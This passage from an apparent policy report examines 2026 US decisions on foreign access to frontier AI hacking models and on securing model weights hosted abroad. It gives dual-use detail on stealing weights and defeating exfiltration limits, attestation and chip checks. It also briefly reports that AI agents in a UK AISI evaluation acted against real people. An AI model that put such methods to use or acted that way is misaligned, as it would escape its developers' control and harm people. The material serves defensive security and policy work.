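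That is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, because one repair to widely used software protects everyone who runs it. It works less well for small countries. Estonia has about 1.3 million people, so an attack on software that only its government uses could never affect close to 100 million people, even if it stopped the whole state from working.

Anthropic did not name the organisations or the countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 countries from the Financial Times, which cited a person familiar with the matter. Eight are in Europe (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), and the others are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan and South Korea. All are on friendly terms with the United States. Anthropic therefore seems to have chosen organisations from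 within a group of acceptable countries, though it has not described its choice that way.

Ten days after Anthropic's announcement, the Commerce Department imposed its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. At the G7 summit in France the following week, Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" because the controls were meant to protect American technology, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026).

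The refusal makes sense if the aim is to keep the technology in the country. It is harder to defend if the aim is to stop hostile hackers, because it also blocks users such as British hospitals. Within two weeks the government accepted a more selective approach. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

Anthropic and the administration then continued to expand Glasswing, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan. It is unclear when each of the 150 organisations got the model. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, describes foreign institutions' access as still unresolved after Washington eased its restrictions.

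### GPT-5.6 and the White House's list

Before the launch of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to offer it first to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American AI company. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted to know that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

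OpenAI complied on 26 June. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI argued that government control of access should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, "global partners" and others.

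Accounts differ on how much the government controlled the partner list. Axios's source said the government had approved the partners, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), understood the group to include only US companies. If so, every foreign organisation had to wait, however well it could protect the model. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

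The press soon reported a more permanent role for the White House. CNBC's article *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies and other bodies get the newest models. Anthropic had made that choice for Glasswing, as had OpenAI for Daybreak, its own programme for defenders. A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration calls participation voluntary.

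Quartz (2026) describes Gold Eagle, a programme the administration launched in mid-July, as a central government body with authority to decide which partners get new models. That would be a larger role than the executive order gave it. Section 2 told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Section 3 deals separately with partner selection, on which developers "collaborate with" the government. If CNBC's sources are right, the clearinghouse also came to control access to the tools for finding those flaws.

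Applicants had little information about how approvals were decided. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called them "almost vibes-based" in June, PYMNTS reports. By September, trusted-partner status had become one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, but companies did not know how the programme worked. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the large developers had read the framework while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. A Dutch hospital network or an Indian bank is even less likely than an American start-up to learn the rules through contacts in Washington.

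### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to negotiate with Anthropic while American policy kept changing. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament asked for ENISA to be able to test the new systems, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*. Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access late that month, and months of argument followed over the type and extent of access. The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the three months from the model's release to selected partners.

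By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The UK AISI did not get it either, although it had been among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

The export controls were in force for only 18 days of the delay. Even if Anthropic made its proposal on the last day of May, ENISA waited 102 days for the confirmation, including 12 before the controls and 72 after Commerce lifted them. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much of those 72 days was due to Anthropic, the EU or Washington.

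ENISA went through a similar process with OpenAI, but this time it got an agreement it could reuse. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that ENISA joined Daybreak in July after months of approaches. It then got GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch. The existing agreement probably explains much of the speed.

The EU AI Act may also have helped. TecnoAndroid treats the Mythos 5 case as one of the first uses of the Commission's power to demand access to models. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, so it may never have needed to make a formal demand. RUSI observes that developers hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. ENISA has an advantage because it is mainly a defender, with its own systems and those of other EU bodies to protect.

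### The request to keep models from British testers

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that ONCD had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reports that a senior US official gave the reason that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. According to Business Standard, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, while the British government played down its importance.

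The request concerned the order of testing and was not a permanent ban. But order matters a great deal for testing before release, because if American testers use all the time up to the launch, British testers get none. British testers can buy access once the model is on sale, but that is no substitute for an early version with reduced safeguards. They also lose the chance to report a problem while the developer can still fix it quietly.

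On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so that American developers could again give the institute early access. Reuters got no immediate comment from the Trump administration, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). OpenAI's acknowledgement that the UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale in November, supports the report. Even so, Britain's early access depends on a policy that the administration reversed within three weeks, and it gave no public explanation for either the request or the reversal.

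### What the delays cost defenders

| What foreigners waited for | Counted from | Counted to | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, for the wider Glasswing group | 7 April, start of Glasswing | 2 June, widening announced | 56, plus the wait for actual access |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for allied citizens and companies | 12 June, controls imposed | 30 June, controls lifted | 18 |
| GPT-5.6, for organisations outside the preview | 26 June, limited preview | 8 July, broad launch cleared | 12 |
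| Mythos 5, for ENISA | 31 May at the latest, Anthropic's proposal | 10 September, access confirmed | At least 102 |
| New models, for the UK AISI | 24 September, request reported | 11 October, reversal reported | 17 |

Glasswing's first results give a rough idea of what a defender loses by waiting. Fifty partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in at most eight weeks, an average of about 25 per partner per week. At that rate, an organisation that waited 12 days for access would miss finding about 40 flaws in that time. But the average probably overstates the loss for most organisations, because the first partners maintain some of the world's most widely used software. Anthropic also reports that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws, so a security team that already has 200 unrepaired flaws loses little by waiting two weeks to find another 50.

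Defenders had other tools in the meantime. A company outside Glasswing could scan its code with Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker public model. From about the start of July, the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model. But without Mythos 5, ENISA could not look for flaws that only the stronger model would find, or judge for itself how dangerous Mythos 5 would be in an attacker's hands.

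ENISA's use of its OpenAI access gives some idea of how valuable such access is. It searched the code of an EU project and found four flaws, one of them high-risk. The high-risk flaw was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program that security teams use to track flaws in other software. The program did not check whether an account-recovery link had already been used, so an attacker might have reused the link to reset the password and take over the account. The developers have fixed all four flaws. In early September, Poland's computer emergency team published six flaws in MikroTik's router software that it had also found with help from OpenAI's models.

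Access to a strong model does not guarantee safety, however. On 22 October, six weeks after the Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5, the Commission detected an AI-run attack on its own systems and took several applications offline. Politico reported that the attackers used ARTEX, a publicly downloadable AI tool for finding weaknesses in computer systems. The EU's emergency response team warned that other attackers would probably start using it, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). The Commission would not say whether it had used AI in its defence. The attack is poor evidence that earlier access would have helped, but it shows that attackers were already using AI against European institutions.

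A long delay matters more than a short one because the advantage of early access is temporary. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 came 100 days later. If the prediction is right, between 27% and 55% of the time to prepare had passed by then.

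### Securing US systems first, and the allies' reply

The administration's case is stronger than its "American companies" remark suggests. Each additional organization that holds a hacking model is another place where a spy could misuse it or steal a login. Some foreign governments also run hacking operations, and may prefer to keep a new flaw secret and exploit it instead of reporting it to the software maker. Allied governments and the United States do this too. American officials have good reason to want to see what a model can do before others get it. When The National asked the State Department whether the restrictions contradicted American efforts to build technology coalitions, the department replied that Washington could both lead in technology and protect it (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*).

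The allies reply that because they share the software, they also share the risks. The British government said in September that "these risks do not stop at national borders". At a meeting on 1 December, several EU ministers called for more international cooperation on AI safety, and France's digital minister rejected the view that AI safety was a matter for other regions and not Europe, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should help shape the controls instead of having rules imposed on them, so that everyone applies similar standards.

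The allies are mostly right about common software. European teams' findings make users of Vulnerability-Lookup and MikroTik routers safer, including those in the United States. Likewise, a US company that fixes its widely used products protects foreign customers who install the fix. That weakens the case for treating allied defenders as competitors for access, but it also means they can benefit from Glasswing without joining it. Their claim to access is strongest for software that American teams are unlikely to examine, such as a national tax system or the controls of a local railway.

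The administration's reason therefore supports giving American testers and the operators of critical systems a short head start with an end date, but not making allied defenders wait without one, especially when the newest open-weight models are only months behind.

### Whether the trusted-partner rules cover foreign governments

As of early December 2026, no public document establishes that foreign governments qualify as "trusted partners" under the executive order. The order does not define the term, and it neither includes nor excludes foreign governments. The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order does not specify whose infrastructure.

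The unpublished framework may set out which foreign governments and companies get access, and when, but Conner still listed this as an open question on 13 October. The September request to withhold models from the UK AISI, and the official's comment that this was standard policy, suggest that there was some rule about foreign testers. The reported reversal suggests that officials could set that rule aside.

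A month later, the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains with the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The ten countries agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). VOA's account of the declaration does not cover who may use American models.

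Some foreign public bodies have access through the developers' own programmes. ENISA has access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and France and Germany have arrangements with OpenAI similar to ENISA's. But no published American rule entitles a foreign government to apply for access, and a government that gets one model has no assurance of getting the next.

### What a workable procedure needs

RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what those denied access can do about it. The events of 2026 also show the need for a deadline and a lasting arrangement with allied testers.

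The US government can publish the conditions for becoming a partner while keeping the hacking threshold classified. The conditions could cover what the applicant defends, who owns it, how it protects its logins, and whether it promises to report flaws to the software's maker. The promise to report flaws matters most for governments, because it separates a defender from an intelligence service that wants new ways to break into systems. The criteria should also allow for organisations whose failure would be disastrous for a small country but would never affect 100 million people.

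A foreign ministry seeking access needs one US official who can give it an answer, even if five agencies advise that official. The order makes the NSA director responsible for designating covered models but does not say who decides on foreign partners. During 2026 the Commerce Department imposed the controls, ONCD and the White House science office made the request about GPT-5.6, Gold Eagle reportedly took over the partner lists, and ONCD made the request about British testers. In October President Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

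The order limits the government's early access to 30 days but sets no deadline for approving a partner. A deadline is useful only if something happens when it passes, so partners that already meet the criteria could get access automatically unless the responsible official refuses in writing by then. New applicants would need more time, but they should also get an answer by a fixed date.

A rejected applicant has very little legal basis for an appeal because the order expressly creates no enforceable rights against the government. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure of any restriction on a model and to guarantee judicial review. These measures would mostly help American developers. Foreign applicants would also need a written reason, with secret details removed, and a reviewer outside the office that refused them. Such a review could, for example, correct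 a mistake about who owns a company without making the government reveal its intelligence sources.

**A standing arrangement with allied testers.** ENISA's experience with OpenAI suggests the first access agreement takes months, while access to the next model can take a week. An agreement should settle in advance which version testers get, whether its safeguards are on, how long they have to test it and who sees the results. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, which makes the same argument likely with each new model. Washington could reasonably insist on strong containment, given that AI agents in a UK AISI evaluation acted against real people and organisations this year. According to VOA, the US and China were preparing in November to discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI, so it would be odd to leave allies without a settled arrangement.

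Such a procedure could run as follows for Heron, the invented model whose government testing starts on 1 March 2027. All the foreign organisations in this example have already qualified under the published criteria, and their approval lasts a year.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | US testers start work |
| 15 March | The UK AISI and other allied testers start, and share serious findings with the US and the developer |
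| 31 March | Qualified partners at home and abroad get early access, unless the named official has refused one in writing |
| 14 April | An independent reviewer decides any appeals |
| 30 April | General release |

American testers still get access two weeks before their allies, and the US government still gets access to Heron 30 days before any defender abroad. A Dutch hospital network that qualifies gets 30 days to search its systems before the general release. If the official refuses it by mistake and the reviewer corrects this on 14 April, the network still has 16 days to search.

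## Hosting a model abroad and protecting its weights

Once a foreign organisation is approved to use a model, someone has to decide where the model will run. A Dutch hospital network may want it in the Netherlands because of rules on patient data, or because a local data centre seems harder for the US government to switch off. The developer worries more about theft of the model's weights.

The US research organisation RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral said that an early customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's models. Both leaks seem to have come from people outside the company who had legitimate access to the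 weights. Such leaks are the main danger in giving weights to a partner.

### Who can steal, read or stop what

| | Service run from the US | US-operated data centre abroad | Weights on a partner's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is best placed to steal the weights | Hackers, and staff of the developer or its cloud company | The same people, plus local staff and the host country's government | The partner, its staff, its government and hackers, unless the hardware keeps the weights encrypted |
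| Who can read the customer's data | The developer, and US authorities with a legal order | The operator, sometimes the developer, and US or local authorities with a legal order | Mainly the partner and local authorities; the developer sees only what the partner sends |
| Who can stop the service | The developer and the US government | The operator and both governments | The partner and its government; the developer too, if the machine needs its regular permission to run |

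A customer who moves from the first arrangement to the second gets faster answers and may satisfy local data rules, but gains little protection against a US order because the operator is still an American company. The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took both models offline worldwide, regardless of where they were hosted. The move also lets the host country's government stop the service by cutting the power or seizing the building.

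Only the third arrangement gives the customer much independence, but it also exposes the weights most. Developers therefore accept it only with strong technical protection, which can give them back some of the control the customer wanted to escape.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection the weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND sorts attackers into five groups by their skills and resources and defines a security level for each group.

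| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

To work out what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of AI companies. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each group of attackers, on a scale from 1 to 5. Protection against a method starts at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method, and every higher level includes it too.

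Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for the three weakest groups of attackers but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A data centre that is safe from criminals may therefore have no defence against some of the methods available to a state. The upper levels are also less certain than the lower ones, because RAND's experts disagreed more about what the strongest attackers can do, and many state operations never become public.

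Hosting a model abroad can raise the security level its developer needs, even if the model stays the same. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly and from a distance. It warns that organisations will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. A host government may have the right to enter the building, inspect imported machines and license the guards. If that government is the attacker, the developer needs level 4 or 5 security on a site it does not fully control.

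### Staff and buildings

Vetting means checking people's identity, work history, finances and foreign ties before they get access, and watching for warning signs afterwards. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired, and its experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. In its security statement for foreign partners, OpenAI promises that nobody will get access to its models, intellectual property or information systems without its direct approval.

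This is harder to do well in another country. American investigators may not be able to check a local engineer's records, and the engineer's government can pressure their family. A developer could exclude local staff, but then the host country pays for a data centre that its own engineers are not allowed to enter. That is likely to cause resentment and suspicion about what goes on inside.

A better approach is to limit what any one person can do. The developer can require two people to approve sensitive changes, and give staff tools that let them run and test the model without copying it. RAND notes that most uses of the weights do not require free access to the whole file. These controls slow maintenance, since an engineer fixing a broken server at night has to wake a colleague to approve the change.

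Staff can also memorize sensitive information and take it with them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, some of which a thief could learn from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Developers can limit this risk by keeping their research in the US and sending only finished models abroad.

Physical security keeps unauthorised people away from the machines with guards, cameras, locked cabinets and sensors that detect tampering. The physical attacks RAND describes range from planting a portable device to armed break-in and military takeover. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Guards can search visitors for such a cable, but they can do little to stop a military takeover.

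Choosing which country hosts a model is itself a security measure. OpenAI says it will assess the risks before each deployment of a new model, and that some advanced models may be too risky to host in certain places. This is sensible, but it means a government that helps pay for a data centre can't be sure the next model will run there.

### Limiting what leaves the data centre

A model's weights are much larger than its answers, so a developer can slow theft of the weights by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. RAND puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes. Suppose that Heron, the invented model, has one terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

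| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Even the slowest connection, at one megabit per second, carries about 125,000 characters of plain text per second. That is enough to serve 500 users at once if each receives 250 characters per second. The limit needs to apply only to outgoing data, so incoming data can move much faster.

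A large service is harder to protect by limiting outgoing bandwidth. Sending answers to 100,000 simultaneous users takes 200 megabits per second, and a thief who controlled the whole connection could copy the weights in about 11 hours. The developer can split the service into 200 groups of machines, each with its own slow outgoing connection, but a thief who controlled all 200 could send a different part of the weights through each and still finish in about 11 hours. The developer therefore has to monitor the total outgoing traffic across all the groups and check that it looks like answers.

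Thieves can also shrink the file by storing each number in 4 bits instead of the original 16. This cuts the terabyte to a quarter and the 93 days to about 23, usually with some loss of quality. The leaked Mistral model was a compressed copy of this kind.

Even 93 days help only if someone notices the theft in that time. According to RAND, most advanced groups that break into networks go undetected for years. A limit on outgoing data slows theft and gives defenders something to look for, but it works only with monitoring. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

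Such limits also benefit customers by making it harder to copy their files in bulk. But they make it harder to run services that produce video and to send large logs to the developer for safety checks.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Ordinary encryption protects weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. To run the model, a computer has to decrypt them, and whoever administers the computer could then copy them from memory. Confidential computing, which Google uses for Gemini on customers' premises, guards against this by letting only a protected part of the hardware work with the decrypted weights.

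Before the machine can decrypt the weights, it has to pass remote attestation, which works roughly like this:

1. The developer sends the encrypted weights to the host and keeps the key.
2. When the machine starts, its hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing even one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key tied to the chip.
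4. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones.
5. If both are right, the server sends the decryption key through a channel that only the protected hardware can read.

The host can then run the model without being able to read it. If the developer publishes the approved software, customers can also use the method to confirm that the machine answering their questions runs a version that does not store those questions. They may ask for that proof in their contracts.

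Attestation shows which software is running but not whether it is secure, so a flaw in an approved program could leak the weights even if every check succeeded. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker. This is usually another American company, which is a drawback for foreign ministries worried about US jurisdiction.

Physical access is the bigger problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to tap the connection between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the secret keys used for attestation. Someone with those keys can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. Confidential computing is therefore a good defence against remote hackers and curious administrators, but a much weaker one against a host with prolonged physical access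 to the machine.

The developer can set the decryption key to expire, so that the machine must pass verification again at regular intervals, such as every week. This limits the damage if someone later changes the software. It also lets the developer stop the service by refusing to renew the key, and the US government could order it to do so. A machine with no outside connection cannot be shut off this way, but the developer then has no regular way to check it. The two sides could compromise on a key that lasts longer, such as six months. If the developer refused renewal early in that term, the customer would have some time to find a replacement.

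### Distillation

None of these measures stops distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The rival needs a starting model and enough chips to train it, but not the original weights. If the questions are mostly about programming, the new model improves mostly at programming. It may also lack the original's safeguards.

RAND's list of attack methods includes distillation and model extraction, which tries to reconstruct the weights. Most of its experts agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific methods was very uncertain. Since then, developers have reported distillation on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A busy programmer could easily reach the average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so reviewing accounts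 one at a time would probably miss most of the fraudulent ones.

Slow connections hardly help either. If those 16 million answers averaged 4,000 characters, they would total 64 gigabytes, which a connection of 1 megabit per second could carry in about six days. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because customers must be able to read the answers they pay for.

The remaining defences are to verify customers' identities, limit how much they can ask, hide the model's detailed reasoning and look for patterns across many accounts. All of these are weaker where the developer cannot see the traffic. Developers can forbid distillation in their contracts, but a contract does little against a company that signs up under a false name.

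It is debatable how much distillation should count against foreign hosting. The accounts described in Anthropic's report used a service already available over the internet, so keeping the servers in Virginia would not have stopped them. A partner with a few hundred known users may be easier to supervise than a public website, as long as the partner is honest.

### The rule that would have licensed weights

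In January 2025, the US government tried to regulate weights directly through the Bureau of Industry and Security's AI Diffusion Rule, which added a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and exempted models whose weights were already public. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners could use exceptions, on conditions that included security requirements. A US developer that wanted to hand such weights to an Emirati company would have needed a licence.

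The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and US partners and allies had protested, according to the same firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control on weights remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until a new rule formally removed it on 19 November 2026.

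Foreign partners face one fewer licence requirement, but it is not clear that they are better off. The old rule set out in advance which weights needed a licence and who was exempt. Since June 2026, partners have known that the Commerce Department can restrict a particular model without such a published rule.

The new rule focuses on chips and who uses them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries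 under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The exporter must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Foreign operators that want American chips must therefore now tell an American supplier about their customers, which some of those customers will dislike.

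### The Abu Dhabi campus

The biggest plan for hosting American AI abroad is in the United Arab Emirates. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two countries announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, according to The National. Under the main terms the Commerce Department gave at the time, the Emirati company G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate its data centres. Large US cloud companies and other approved providers would get the computing power. The UAE would bring its national security rules closer to American ones and protect US technology against diversion.

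The UAE also agreed to invest in US data centres at least as large as those in the UAE. OpenAI's programme for foreign governments similarly requires partner countries to help pay for expanding Stargate, its US data centre project.

The campus belongs in the middle column of the table above. Having Americans run it reduces the risk that a local company copies the weights, but the buildings, power supply and police are Emirati. The announced terms cover chips and computing power but set no security level for the weights. An agreement to host the strongest models there would need to set one, and RAND's levels would be a natural starting point.

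The UAE's access to chips has changed repeatedly since then. In July 2026, Varghese reported in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* that a change in export controls had eased access. The November rule then introduced a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, so companies on the list can carry on much as before while others may have to apply. That gives Washington precise control over who runs the chips, but other Gulf companies may decide it is safest to have a second supplier.

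### The American AI Exports Program

One part of the Commerce Department restricts exports, while another promotes them through the American AI Exports Program. According to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), companies had submitted 78 applications by early July, each for a complete package from hardware to software applications. Designated packages may get federal finance, government advocacy and faster review of export licences.

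In November, Commerce designated 33 consortia, led by 19 companies. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* says that selection brings government support but not an export contract. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that Salesforce leads one of the chosen groups. A second route opened on 30 November for groups formed around a particular foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the parts the buyer wants.

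That second route should suit countries that already have their own data centres or prefer local applications. A buyer that wants to run American models on locally owned machines would have had little use for a complete package. But the more layers a foreign partner supplies, the less control the developer has over the systems around its weights, so these deals will probably need the closest security review.

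Critics say the programme lacks strategy. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that it should serve as economic statecraft and not just approve deals companies would make anyway. As one way to do that, Washington could give its fastest licence reviews to packages that meet a published standard for protecting weights and customers' data. Foreign buyers would then know what the government's approval meant, and sellers would have a commercial reason to pay for the protection.

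### The San Francisco Declaration

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) contains the full text of the supply-chain declaration that the United States and nine partners signed on 15 November 2026. The partners all belong to Pax Silica, a US-led group on technology supplies, and none is in the EU.

The declaration describes two things worth protecting. The first is sensitive technology, including software and knowledge, that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage if it were stolen or illicitly transferred. The declaration doesn't mention model weights, but a frontier model's weights seem to fit. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy and digital platforms. The definition covers the exposure of data flowing through these systems as well as their disruption, so it also includes part of what worries foreign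 customers.

The signatories call this protection a "shared endeavor" and plan working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. They did not agree on a security level for data centres, on inspections or on what happens after a theft, and the United States did not promise its partners access to models. For now the declaration is a list of shared concerns, but the security working group could turn it into common rules for vetting staff or checking machines. Partners would then face one set of requirements, when they might otherwise face a different set from each American company.

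Three of the nine partners, Singapore, the UAE and Israel, faced new US restrictions on the same day they signed a statement on trusted technology partnerships. The Commerce Department's chip rule, released that day, introduced licence requirements for Singapore and the UAE, with exceptions. It also prevents chip designers based in Israel from qualifying as "authorized", which according to Holland & Knight will disrupt their business immediately unless they already have approval. The US has a reason for some of these restrictions, since smugglers have used Southeast Asian countries as transit points.

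*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that politicises the supply chain. Beijing has an obvious interest in saying so, but countries outside the group may find the description plausible as long as nobody publishes how to join.

### Checking where chips are

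The conflict between security and trust is clearest in proposals to check the location of exported chips. The US has good reason to want such checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. A typical smuggler sets up a company in a country such as Malaysia, imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on, after which the company disappears. The Bureau of Industry and Security has too few people to track every shipment.

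One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the message, and the chip returns a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

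A quick response is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because a smuggler can delay a response but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows. A slow response proves little, because network congestion may have caused the delay, and a chip that never responds may be in China or in a disconnected government data centre in Singapore. Someone has to follow up in these cases with a visit or a request for records. According to Transformer, the method uses a feature that modern chips already have, and researchers have demonstrated it on the H100.

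Checking a chip's location by measuring a delay doesn't switch the chip off, but a foreign owner may still fear that the next version will. A manufacturer could design chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a valid permission that depends on their location. Smuggled chips would then be useless, which would deter smuggling much more than detection does. But whoever issues the permissions could also stop a hospital's computers during a trade dispute, and so could a hacker who obtained the signing keys.

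China raised this fear publicly on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and claims by US experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors allowing remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches and should never have them, because a built-in switch would help hackers.

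China published no technical evidence for its suspicion, and it had its own reasons to discourage dependence on American chips. Nvidia had just as clear an interest in denying it. Outsiders cannot easily determine who is right, because a chip contains billions of components and a lot of secret software. The episode does show that a proposal in Congress can damage trust in a product before the product changes.

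### Where the US proposals stand

The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan supported exploring location checks that July. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version 42–0 in March 2026, but accounts of what it required differ. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and that it accepted some existing security practices. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a release from the House's China committee, says it did require location verification. The bill may have required verification without specifying the method.

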